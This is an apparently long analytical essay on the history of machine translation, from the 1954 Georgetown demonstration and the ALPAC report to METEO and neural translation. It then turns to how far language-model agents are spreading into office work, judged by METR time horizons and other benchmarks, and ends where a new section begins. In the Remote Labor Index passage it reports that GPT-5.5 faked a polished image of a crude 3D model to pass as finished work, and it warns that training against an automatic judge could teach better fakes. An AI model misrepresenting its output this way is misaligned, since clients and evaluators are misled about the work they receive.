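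### Sixty sentences in New York

Dostert and Paul Garvin, both of Georgetown University, did the linguistic work for the demonstration, and IBM programmed it on its 701 computer. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reports that the machine translated more than sixty sentences about subjects such as chemistry, law and politics. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words.

The rules relied on number tags on the words. Russian puts "general" before "major", so the dictionary gave *gyeneral* the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. When the program read a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules added words, dropped them or chose between meanings. The Russian *o* can mean "about" or "of", for example, and a tag on *nauka* ("science") made the program choose "of".

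The linguists picked sentences that these rules could handle. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 sentences from several accounts, many of them near-copies, such as "They prepare TNT", "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "TNT is prepared by chemical method out of coal". Before using the computer, the team gave the instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials also produced the right translations. The demonstration therefore showed that a machine could follow good instructions, but it did not test how many instructions translating ordinary Russian would need.

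Dostert guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or 200 words per rule. The demonstration had about 42 words per rule, so he was assuming that each rule would cover nearly five times as many words as the vocabulary grew. Plumb (1954) wrote on the front page of the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. That was reasonable, but storage was not the main difficulty.

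### Why more words and rules did not help

A larger dictionary contains more words with several meanings. If each word in a ten-word sentence has two possible translations, there are 1,024 combinations, and with three each there are about 59,000. New rules also interfere with old ones, and the number of pairs that might conflict grows from 15 with six rules to 4,950 with 100.

In 1951 MIT appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician behind the term "first-step fallacy", as the first researcher in machine translation. In 1960 he argued that no set of rules would resolve some ambiguities. In his example, a boy finds his lost toy box: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit in a writing pen. The grammar doesn't help, since "the ink was in the pen" has the same form. A machine would need facts about the sizes of boxes and pens, along with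 countless others, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to try to supply them all. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible.

Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, agreed that the work had reached a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it translated. He was convinced that this would be possible one day, but said nobody knew when.

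### What ALPAC measured

By 1964 the American agencies funding the research wanted to know what it had produced, so they asked for an expert committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had yet machine-translated general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody would soon.

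The committee drew on a test in which people read the same Russian documents in different translations. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Readers of machine output that an editor had corrected were still 11% slower, and their comprehension was 13% lower. One program had translated a word in a list of crops as "onion/bow", so the reader had to choose the meaning.

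Machine translation was not cheap either. At the US Air Force's translation centre, machine output with human editing cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Staff translators cost $40, but contractors cost $33, and a government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words. (English usually needs more words than Russian, so the last gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

Unedited machine output was cheaper to produce but took longer to read. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the committee considered human translation cheaper overall for any document with more than 20 readers.

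ALPAC also found little unmet demand. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and over ten years it had spent some $20 million trying to automate it. In terms of the earlier investment model, the committee lowered its estimates of both the value of success and the chance of achieving it.

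Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made researchers almost ashamed of their interest in the subject. But the decline had started earlier. Georgetown's project received no money after 1963, and three other universities had ended theirs by 1964. A project at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

The ALPAC report printed recent translations of a Russian article on space biology beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins considers this unfair, because the 1954 program was built to translate those particular sentences, while the later systems were given text that nobody had prepared for them. He is right that the comparison is poor evidence of how much progress was made in those ten years, but it does show how misleading the demonstration had been. He also puts the true spending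 on American research nearer $12–13 million, which would still have been a large sum for such limited results.

His most serious objection is that ALPAC considered only Americans who needed to read Russian. It ignored businesses and other countries, and its finding about demand depended on that choice.

### Weather bulletins and aircraft manuals

Canada had far more to translate because its government must serve the public in both English and French. Its Translation Bureau handled 73 million words in 1968–69 and 276 million in 1981–82, according to *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (Macklovitch, 1984). Canada began funding research in 1965, and *Les voies actuelles de la TAO au Canada* (Isabelle and Macklovitch) notes that the country's young projects escaped the damage from the ALPAC report.

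By 1973 a group at the University of Montreal called TAUM had an experimental system for general English, but no computer could hold the whole program in its working memory, so the group looked for simpler text and chose weather bulletins. *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* (Kittredge, 1981) explains how the resulting system, METEO, worked. Nearly every sentence in a bulletin belongs to one of five types and has no ordinary verb, as in "Rain today ending late this afternoon". The dictionary marked words such as "rain" and "snow" as atmospheric conditions, and the program built the rest of the sentence around them. If it couldn't analyse a sentence completely, it passed the sentence to a human translator.

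METEO went into daily use in 1977. Accounts of its workload range from 11,000 to 30,000 words a day. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*, give 8.5 million words a year, or about 23,000 a day. A later version remained in service until 2001.

In 1976 the Translation Bureau asked TAUM for a second system, to translate the maintenance manuals of a new patrol aircraft, which contained about 90 million words. Officials estimated that four specialists would need ten years to translate them, by which time the aircraft would be obsolete. Even this estimate was optimistic, since it required each translator to complete more than two million words a year.

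TAUM-AVIATION also had a successful demonstration in March 1979, when it translated the aircraft's hydraulics manuals in front of television cameras. In an independent evaluation a year later, reviewers rated its translations at about 80% of the human standard, but the system had produced nothing for a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. Including revision, its translations cost 18.3 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human ones.

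| | METEO | TAUM-AVIATION |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Weather bulletins | Aircraft maintenance manuals |
| Typical sentence | "Rain today ending late this afternoon" | "Remove fitting and drain plug" |
| Grammar | Five basic sentence types | Much of English grammar, plus long strings of nouns |
| Left untranslated | About 20% | 20–40% |
| Revision of the rest | Normally none | Normally needed |
| Volume | Millions of words a year | About 100,000 words in all |

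METEO and TAUM-AVIATION differed more in how much revision their translations needed than in how much text they left untranslated. METEO's translations could be sent out without revision. According to Kittredge, a reviser took at least twice as long to correct TAUM-AVIATION's output as to correct a human translator's first draft.

The dictionary was an even bigger problem. "Remove fitting and drain plug" could be one instruction or two, depending on whether "drain" is a noun or a verb. To choose correctly, the program needed a dictionary entry recording that people drain tanks but not plugs. This is the same problem as the box and the pen, and TAUM's linguists solved it by hand, one word at a time. The evaluator estimated that one person could add at most 450 terms a year, at about $49 each. The English dictionary had 4,054 entries in 1981, while a technical field may use tens of thousands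 of terms. At the evaluator's rate, 20,000 more would have cost $980,000 and taken one person 44 years. Kittredge, however, thought a specialist might add a thousand in several months.

The evaluator also calculated that the system would have to translate five to six million words a year to pay for the eight people needed to run it. At the measured costs, no volume would have been enough, because each word cost 3.8 cents more to translate with the system than with human translators, but the evaluator expected that gap to close. The Bureau translated 276 million words a year, but fewer than five million of them came from hydraulics manuals or similar texts, too little to meet that threshold, and other subjects would have needed new dictionary work.

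Commercial systems with simpler dictionaries were cheaper to extend. But when the Bureau tried three of them, the revisers found the output so hard to correct that they often translated the original again from scratch.

The Bureau spent over $2.7 million on machine translation between 1976 and 1980. In September 1981 it gave up on using TAUM-AVIATION for the manuals, and TAUM, which had no other funding, disbanded. Macklovitch, a former member, defends the system as a scientific success but accepts that some kinds of text were too complex for its method.

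### Learning from translations people had already made

ALPAC had admired a modest system in Luxembourg that helped human translators but did not translate text itself. A translator underlined a difficult term, and a computer searched past translations for the sentence that matched most closely. Each query added to the collection, so the system became more useful as people used it. Later systems learned from such collections how to translate.

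Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to build translation systems from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which existed in both English and French. Their program matched up the sentences and estimated from millions of examples which words tended to translate which. To translate a French sentence *f*, it searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first term is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the program estimated from English text. The second is the probability that *f* would be the French translation of *e*, which it estimated from the paired sentences.

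Suppose the program has to translate *bouchon de vidange*. The paired sentences give this French phrase a probability of 0.4 if the English was "emptying stopper" and 0.3 if it was "drain plug". But "drain plug" is 200 times more common in English, so its combined score is 150 times higher, and the program picks it without a linguist having to record that plugs cannot be drained. Statistical translation removed most of the hand-written rules and dictionary entries that had made TAUM-AVIATION so expensive to extend.

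These systems still worked with a few words at a time and treated each word as a separate symbol, so examples containing "plug" didn't help them translate "stopper". Neural translation, which several groups developed from 2014, removed both limits. It represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and it takes the whole sentence into account before choosing each word. Google began switching its public service to this method in 2016 and reported 60% fewer errors than with its older system, though on a set of isolated, simple sentences.

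Early neural systems usually translated each sentence separately, which caused a problem that TAUM's engineers had already met. French has several words for "valve", depending on the type. In "Remove hydraulic filter bypass valve. This valve is located below accumulator No. 1", the second sentence doesn't give the type. A large language model can read both sentences together, along with many pages around them. It also learns mostly from untranslated text, so it needs fewer paired examples and picks up some general knowledge, such as the fact that children keep toys in playpens. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen is no longer a good test, because people have quoted it so often that a model may have seen the answer.

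Language models now compete with the best specialised translation systems, but they haven't solved machine translation. *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* presents the 2024 findings of the field's main annual comparison. The 2025 comparison deliberately used harder texts, and its report is titled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

Languages with little written text remain difficult because all of these methods learn from text. Inuktitut, spoken in northern Canada, has more text available than most small languages because the legislature of Nunavut publishes its debates in both Inuktitut and English. Even so, Environment Canada was still asking suppliers in 2024 about AI that could translate free-form text between English, French and Inuktitut (*Demande d'information concernant les modèles d'intelligence artificielle pour la traduction de textes*). The weather service's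 existing translation tool had learned only from past bulletins and alerts.

### What happened to the translators

Before METEO, a weather translator in Montreal had 30 minutes to return each bulletin, and the work was so repetitive that boredom led to many mistakes. With METEO, translators handled the sentences it could not analyse. Canada's weather translators now supervise an AI tool. The Government of Canada's *Translating Mother Nature* describes a shift when one translator processed about 11,000 words, a load it calls insurmountable without technology. Environment Canada expects 90% of translations of its most urgent bulletins within two minutes.

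Elsewhere, much of the work has moved from translating to correcting machine output. ALPAC had tested this with 22 translators, of whom eight found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. Correcting took them as long as translating, yet they said they would do it for less money per word. Better output has presumably made correcting faster, but translators do not necessarily benefit from the time saved. In 2025 the economists Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes reported that translators' jobs had grown more slowly in the parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate faster. Most of their data came from before large language models.

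### The ceiling of a method

Machine translation kept improving after hand-written rules reached their limit. There was good evidence in 1981 that TAUM's method would become too expensive as it spread to new subjects, because each one needed thousands of new entries. That evidence could not show what a program would cost if nobody had to write the entries. ALPAC was careful to concede that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but Bar-Hillel mistakenly treated a strong objection to one way of giving machines knowledge as an objection to every way. Yngve's undated forecast has held up best.

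This distinction would not have helped TAUM. Its funders needed a system that could translate manuals within a few years, and the next method arrived too late for them. Investors who are right that a goal is reachable can still lose their whole investment if they back a method that cannot reach it.

The early success contributed little to the later one. IBM and the University of Montreal were both prominent again, in statistical and neural translation respectively, but their new systems were not based on the old rules. The statistical idea also predated the demonstration, since the mathematician Warren Weaver had compared translation to code-breaking in 1949. ALPAC credited the research with transforming the study of grammar, but Hutchins thinks many would now dispute that claim.

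The demonstration may even have done harm by raising hopes that went unmet, which led to the ALPAC report and the loss of American funding. But more money would probably not have ended the stall much sooner. Learning to translate from examples requires large digital collections of translated text and computers that can process them, and the 1960s had neither.

METEO left useful data for its successor, the present weather tool, which learned from 20 years of bulletins translated by a team that had worked with machines since 1977. Those bulletins helped with translating more weather bulletins, but IBM's researchers needed examples for general translation, and these came from parliamentary debates translated by people.

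## Language-model agents beyond programming

The methods used to train models to translate from examples were also used to train models to write software. A coding agent is a large language model with access to tools. It reads a project's files, edits some of them, runs the program, and uses any error messages to try again. Programming is the first market for such agents, and the next is other office work, such as accounts, contracts, designs and research reports. By December 2026 agents could do a good deal of this office work, but they seemed much less reliable at it than at programming.

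Programming dominated early use. In February 2025 Anthropic published a study of about a million conversations with its model Claude. According to SMARTmania's *Revoluce (zatím) odložena*, 37.2% of the queries were for computer and mathematical jobs and 7.9% were for office and administrative ones. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its own product, and the share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of how useful that code is.

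Agents can now also work for days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself working on parts of the job, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

### Why programming came first

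Models could learn programming from the enormous amount of code that developers have published, along with the bug reports and discussions that explain it. But the records of ordinary office work mostly stay inside the companies that made them.

Automatic tests probably mattered even more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps behind the successful ones more likely. A coding problem can come with a test that scores thousands of attempts without human help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that this method has driven gains in coding and maths but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

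Tests also make a mediocre agent useful. If an agent solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97), and running the test identifies which one. Without a test, somebody has to read all ten, which may take longer than doing the job. Failed attempts at programming also do little harm, since a bad attempt on a copy of the program wastes a little computing time, whereas a wrong payment or a careless email to a client is hard to take back.

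Programmers were good first customers for language-model agents because they could check the code the agents wrote. A shopkeeper who asks an agent for a contract may not discover what is wrong with it until there is a dispute.

Some results take even longer to verify. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the service's first issues. Anyone can check that the model read the agendas, but it will take about a year to find out whether the business earns $20,000.

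### Revenue and time horizons

Customers' spending suggests that agents are more than a good demonstration. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.1 in Dueling Releases With OpenAI*, and had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so neither company had necessarily received that much over a year. The totals also don't show how much comes from programming, or from customers who are still experimenting.

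The best-known measure of what the models can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original tasks ranged from a second of a software developer's work to research problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours.

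In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR released a new version of its test with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

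A model with a time horizon of a week can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the original graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software could score every task, no task involved other people or agents, resources were rarely scarce, and mistakes were heavily penalized in only a few tasks. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

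Most of these criticisms concern how far the results extend beyond programming, and Witkin is largely right about that. But he goes too far in doubting that the graph shows anything of substance. If METR's testers were unusually slow, every time horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would be much the same. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress on work that software can check.

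### What the horizons imply about reliability

Few firms would delegate work that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes and the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

Suppose that a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* would be

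$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ is the failure rate. This falls to 80% when λ*t* is 0.223 and to 50% when λ*t* is 0.693, so the 80% horizon would be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Mythos Preview should have had an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. The actual ratio was at most 0.19. On tasks of about three hours the model failed 20% of the time, when a constant failure rate would have predicted 13% at most.

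Uneven difficulty could explain the extra failures. Suppose a model can never do one task in ten, whatever the task's length, and fails at a constant rate as it works on the others. The ratio would then be 0.20, close to the one for Mythos Preview. Such a model would never succeed more than 90% of the time, however short its tasks. If errors arise at a steady rate, a firm can divide a long job into short pieces and have someone check each one. If the model can't do certain kinds of task, shorter pieces won't help, but the firm may be able to learn which kinds those are and keep them for people, as Waymo keeps its taxis off certain roads.

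The ratio alone can't prove this explanation. METR's figures come from a fitted curve, and errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people would also lower the ratio by flattening the curve. Extending the curve to higher success rates is even less reliable. With horizons of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success and 16 hours at 50%, the curve implies that Mythos Preview would reach 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes.

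METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest ones. Lee points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The title of the November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

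AA-AnalystAgent tests office work with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, the model would be right on about 91% of single attempts (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62). Or it might always get the same 62.5% of the questions right and always get the rest wrong. An employer who could tell the two groups of questions apart would probably prefer the second case, because they could completely trust the answers to the first group.

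### Thousands of short office tasks

METR's original graph covers few kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested models on a far wider range. They started from the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation and kept those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then wrote 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

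Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' rate of minimally sufficient answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The title refers to two ways automation might arrive. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, in which a 60% success rate fell only to about 53% for tasks ten times as long. With the steeper decline they calculated from METR's earlier data, it would fall to about 34%.

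Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate. This figure is easy to misread because doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a 2-point gain in the success rate counts as a doubling of task length. They recognise this and prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose 8 to 10 points a year.

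Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will complete most of these tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time. They assume that the odds of success will keep growing at the same rate. When a success rate rises from 60% to 70% in 15 months, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Starting from 57%, the estimated rate for a task of median length in mid-2024, six years of such growth would raise the success rate to about 92%. They call the projection an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast. They also measured the trend over little more than a year, which is a short period from which to project six years ahead.

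In this study, the models' answers were acceptable on 63.9% of office and administrative tasks, compared with 55.6% of computer and mathematical ones. The computer tasks were much longer on average, and the models had to answer in writing, so they could not run code and fix it, which is what makes them good at programming. The results are still good evidence that models can do the written parts of office work about as well as the written parts of technical work.

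However, each question contained all the information the model needed, and answers could be no longer than 700 words. An office worker often has to find the information first, open the right file, or ask a colleague what the request meant. A 92% success rate on separate tasks would also leave mistakes in many jobs that combine several tasks.

Agents have also improved on newer tests that require them to complete several steps on a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the work companies most want to automate, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon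 had reached 53.9% and Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4%, so even the best model fell well short of full marks.

### Whole projects for a client

The Remote Labor Index compares agents with freelancers on complete projects. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from real jobs in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and took them a median of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

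The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The highest score is now 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, but the leaderboard does not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so it probably understates the best current models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the rise took less than a year. Some of the rise came from better tools and more computing rather than better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent criticising its work.

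Because only 15.8% of its results pass, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per acceptable result if it spent its full $150 on every project, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. If it spent half as much, each acceptable result would cost about $475. Neither figure includes paying someone to find the one result in six that is good enough.

Language models can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models' work. The automatic judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a polished picture of it. A judge could only detect the fake by opening the 3D file. The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers can use it to compare them.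 But if they used it to train a model, the model might learn to produce better fakes.

The index also does not support a single time horizon for office work. Models succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on shorter ones. In minutes, they could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

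The index includes tasks such as making 3D models and animated advertisements, which few office workers do, so 15.8% is not the share of office work that agents can do. It also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is probably harder for agents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could automate whole professions.

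Two tests from autumn 2026 come closer to what an employer needs. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both organisations do unusual work, but they are well placed to judge it, and neither sells a rival product.

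### From more output to better results

An agent can produce more work without helping a firm achieve more. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

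Activity could grow faster than releases even if the extra code was good because, as with radiologists, speeding up one task does not speed up the whole job equally. If a team spent 36% of its time on a release writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing what users dislike, then writing code 2.8 times as fast would allow 30% more releases if nothing else changed. The missing downloads are more worrying because they suggest that people did not want much more software than before, although new products may take time to find users.

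McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own reports, and a firm may pay for training and new software well before it sees a benefit.

The US Census Bureau surveys a broader range of firms, and the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). The measure counts firms, most of which are small, and a firm that uses AI for an occasional email counts as much as one that has automated its accounts. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of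 the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, is the source of the often-repeated claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into custom AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. On these figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was 75%, not 95%. A tool counted as successful only if the people interviewed thought it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations, it represents about three of them.

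The same report found that about 40% of organisations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT. The report therefore supports the narrow claim that many custom projects in early 2025 had produced little benefit for their cost, but it is poor evidence that AI fails in companies. The agents of late 2026 are also much more capable than the tools those companies tried.

Distrust may slow adoption even where agents work well. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May that a new record for working without supervision would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. That caution is reasonable as long as managers cannot tell a good result from a convincing bad one. Some of the demand is for people who use AI. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had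 larger budgets and involved more hours, though both companies profit from such work.

Language-model agents have not saturated prematurely. Their scores on office tasks and their developers' revenue were both still rising in late 2026. But they have not yet shown that a typical firm can hand a whole office job over to them and profit from it.

### When physical work limits the value of intelligence

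Agents could succeed at office work and still add less to the economy than their developers expect. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which includes anything a person could do remotely. A school, for example, needs teachers and classrooms as well as teaching materials. AI can improve the materials, but a teacher still has to use them with the children.

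Their model combines physical output *P* and intelligence output *I* in a standard formula from economics. With equal weights, total output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*ρ* measures how easily one part can replace the other. The two are complements, meaning each needs the other, when *ρ* is negative, and substitutes when it is between 0 and 1. The table uses invented values of −1 and 0.5 for *ρ* and keeps physical output at 1.

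| Intelligence output | Total output, complements | Total output, substitutes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266.1 |

In the column for complements, the first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 82% to output and the next adds about 9%. Output cannot exceed 2, however good AI becomes. Kording and Marinescu think complements are the more realistic case, and take their main estimate of substitutability from studies of labour and machinery in manufacturing. In their main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over intelligence tasks, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs.

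Their model allows AI to replace people in every intelligence task, so it gives no reason to expect agents to stall in offices. It concerns the value of that success, which is *V* in the investment model. Even at the limit in the table, total output would double, so the market could still be enormous despite a ceiling on the value of intelligence.

The ceiling could also rise. If AI helps engineers build better robots, *P* will grow too, although the slow progress of home robots suggests this could take a long time. Some physical services may also become virtual. Kording and Marinescu accept that this would make the two parts more substitutable and allow growth to continue. They cite evidence that pupils did worse when lessons went online during the pandemic, which is a fair reason for doubt. But the online lessons of 2020 did not include a tutor that could answer each child's questions,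 so they are a weak test of what later software could do.

### Dependence on continued investment

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how progress could slow if AI earns too little, because investors may then cut the spending on computing and research that produces better models. In the investment model, disappointing results would lower investors' estimate of *p*, the chance of success.

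Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report on first-quarter earnings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported annualised revenues total about $135 billion, less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because data centres last for years and serve other customers, and other companies also earn money from AI. Stanford HAI found that worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and was concentrated in a small number of companies and deals, so a few investors changing their minds could have a large effect.

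The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported in April that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that METR's curve would keep rising. That curve mostly describes programming and other work that software can check. Investors who use it to value all office work risk committing the first-step fallacy.

The strongest reply is that revenue from the first market already funds part of the next step. The Roomba's sales could not have paid for a general home robot, but Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about $60 billion in a year. The four large technology companies can also draw on profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, so they don't have to persuade new investors every few months. Such profits can fund a project through a disappointing year, although General Motors was also profitable and still closed Cruise.

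Better models may also require less additional money. In November METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic's research, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks. However, the finding concerns only the acceleration. Anthropic still needed a great deal of computing to make any progress, so the study can't show what would happen if the budget were cut. The rate also comes from benchmark scores, which are less informative about work that can't be scored automatically.

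If spending fell, the models already trained would remain. A finished model, like a robotic warehouse that is already paid for, is worth running as long as customers pay more than it costs to operate. Those costs have been falling. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Firms could keep learning which jobs to give such models for years after developers stopped training larger ones.

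## Whether early success predicts later scaling, across many technologies

The history of other technologies can help forecast whether language-model agents will spread from programming to other office work, but only if the examples are representative. Famous cases are not representative, because people remember the Roomba, which sold in the tens of millions, and the 1954 translation demonstration, which misled so many people, but forget the products that passed a trial, sold a few hundred units and disappeared. Famous cases can show how a technology stalls. To learn how often this happens, researchers have to start from a list of projects and record what became of each one.

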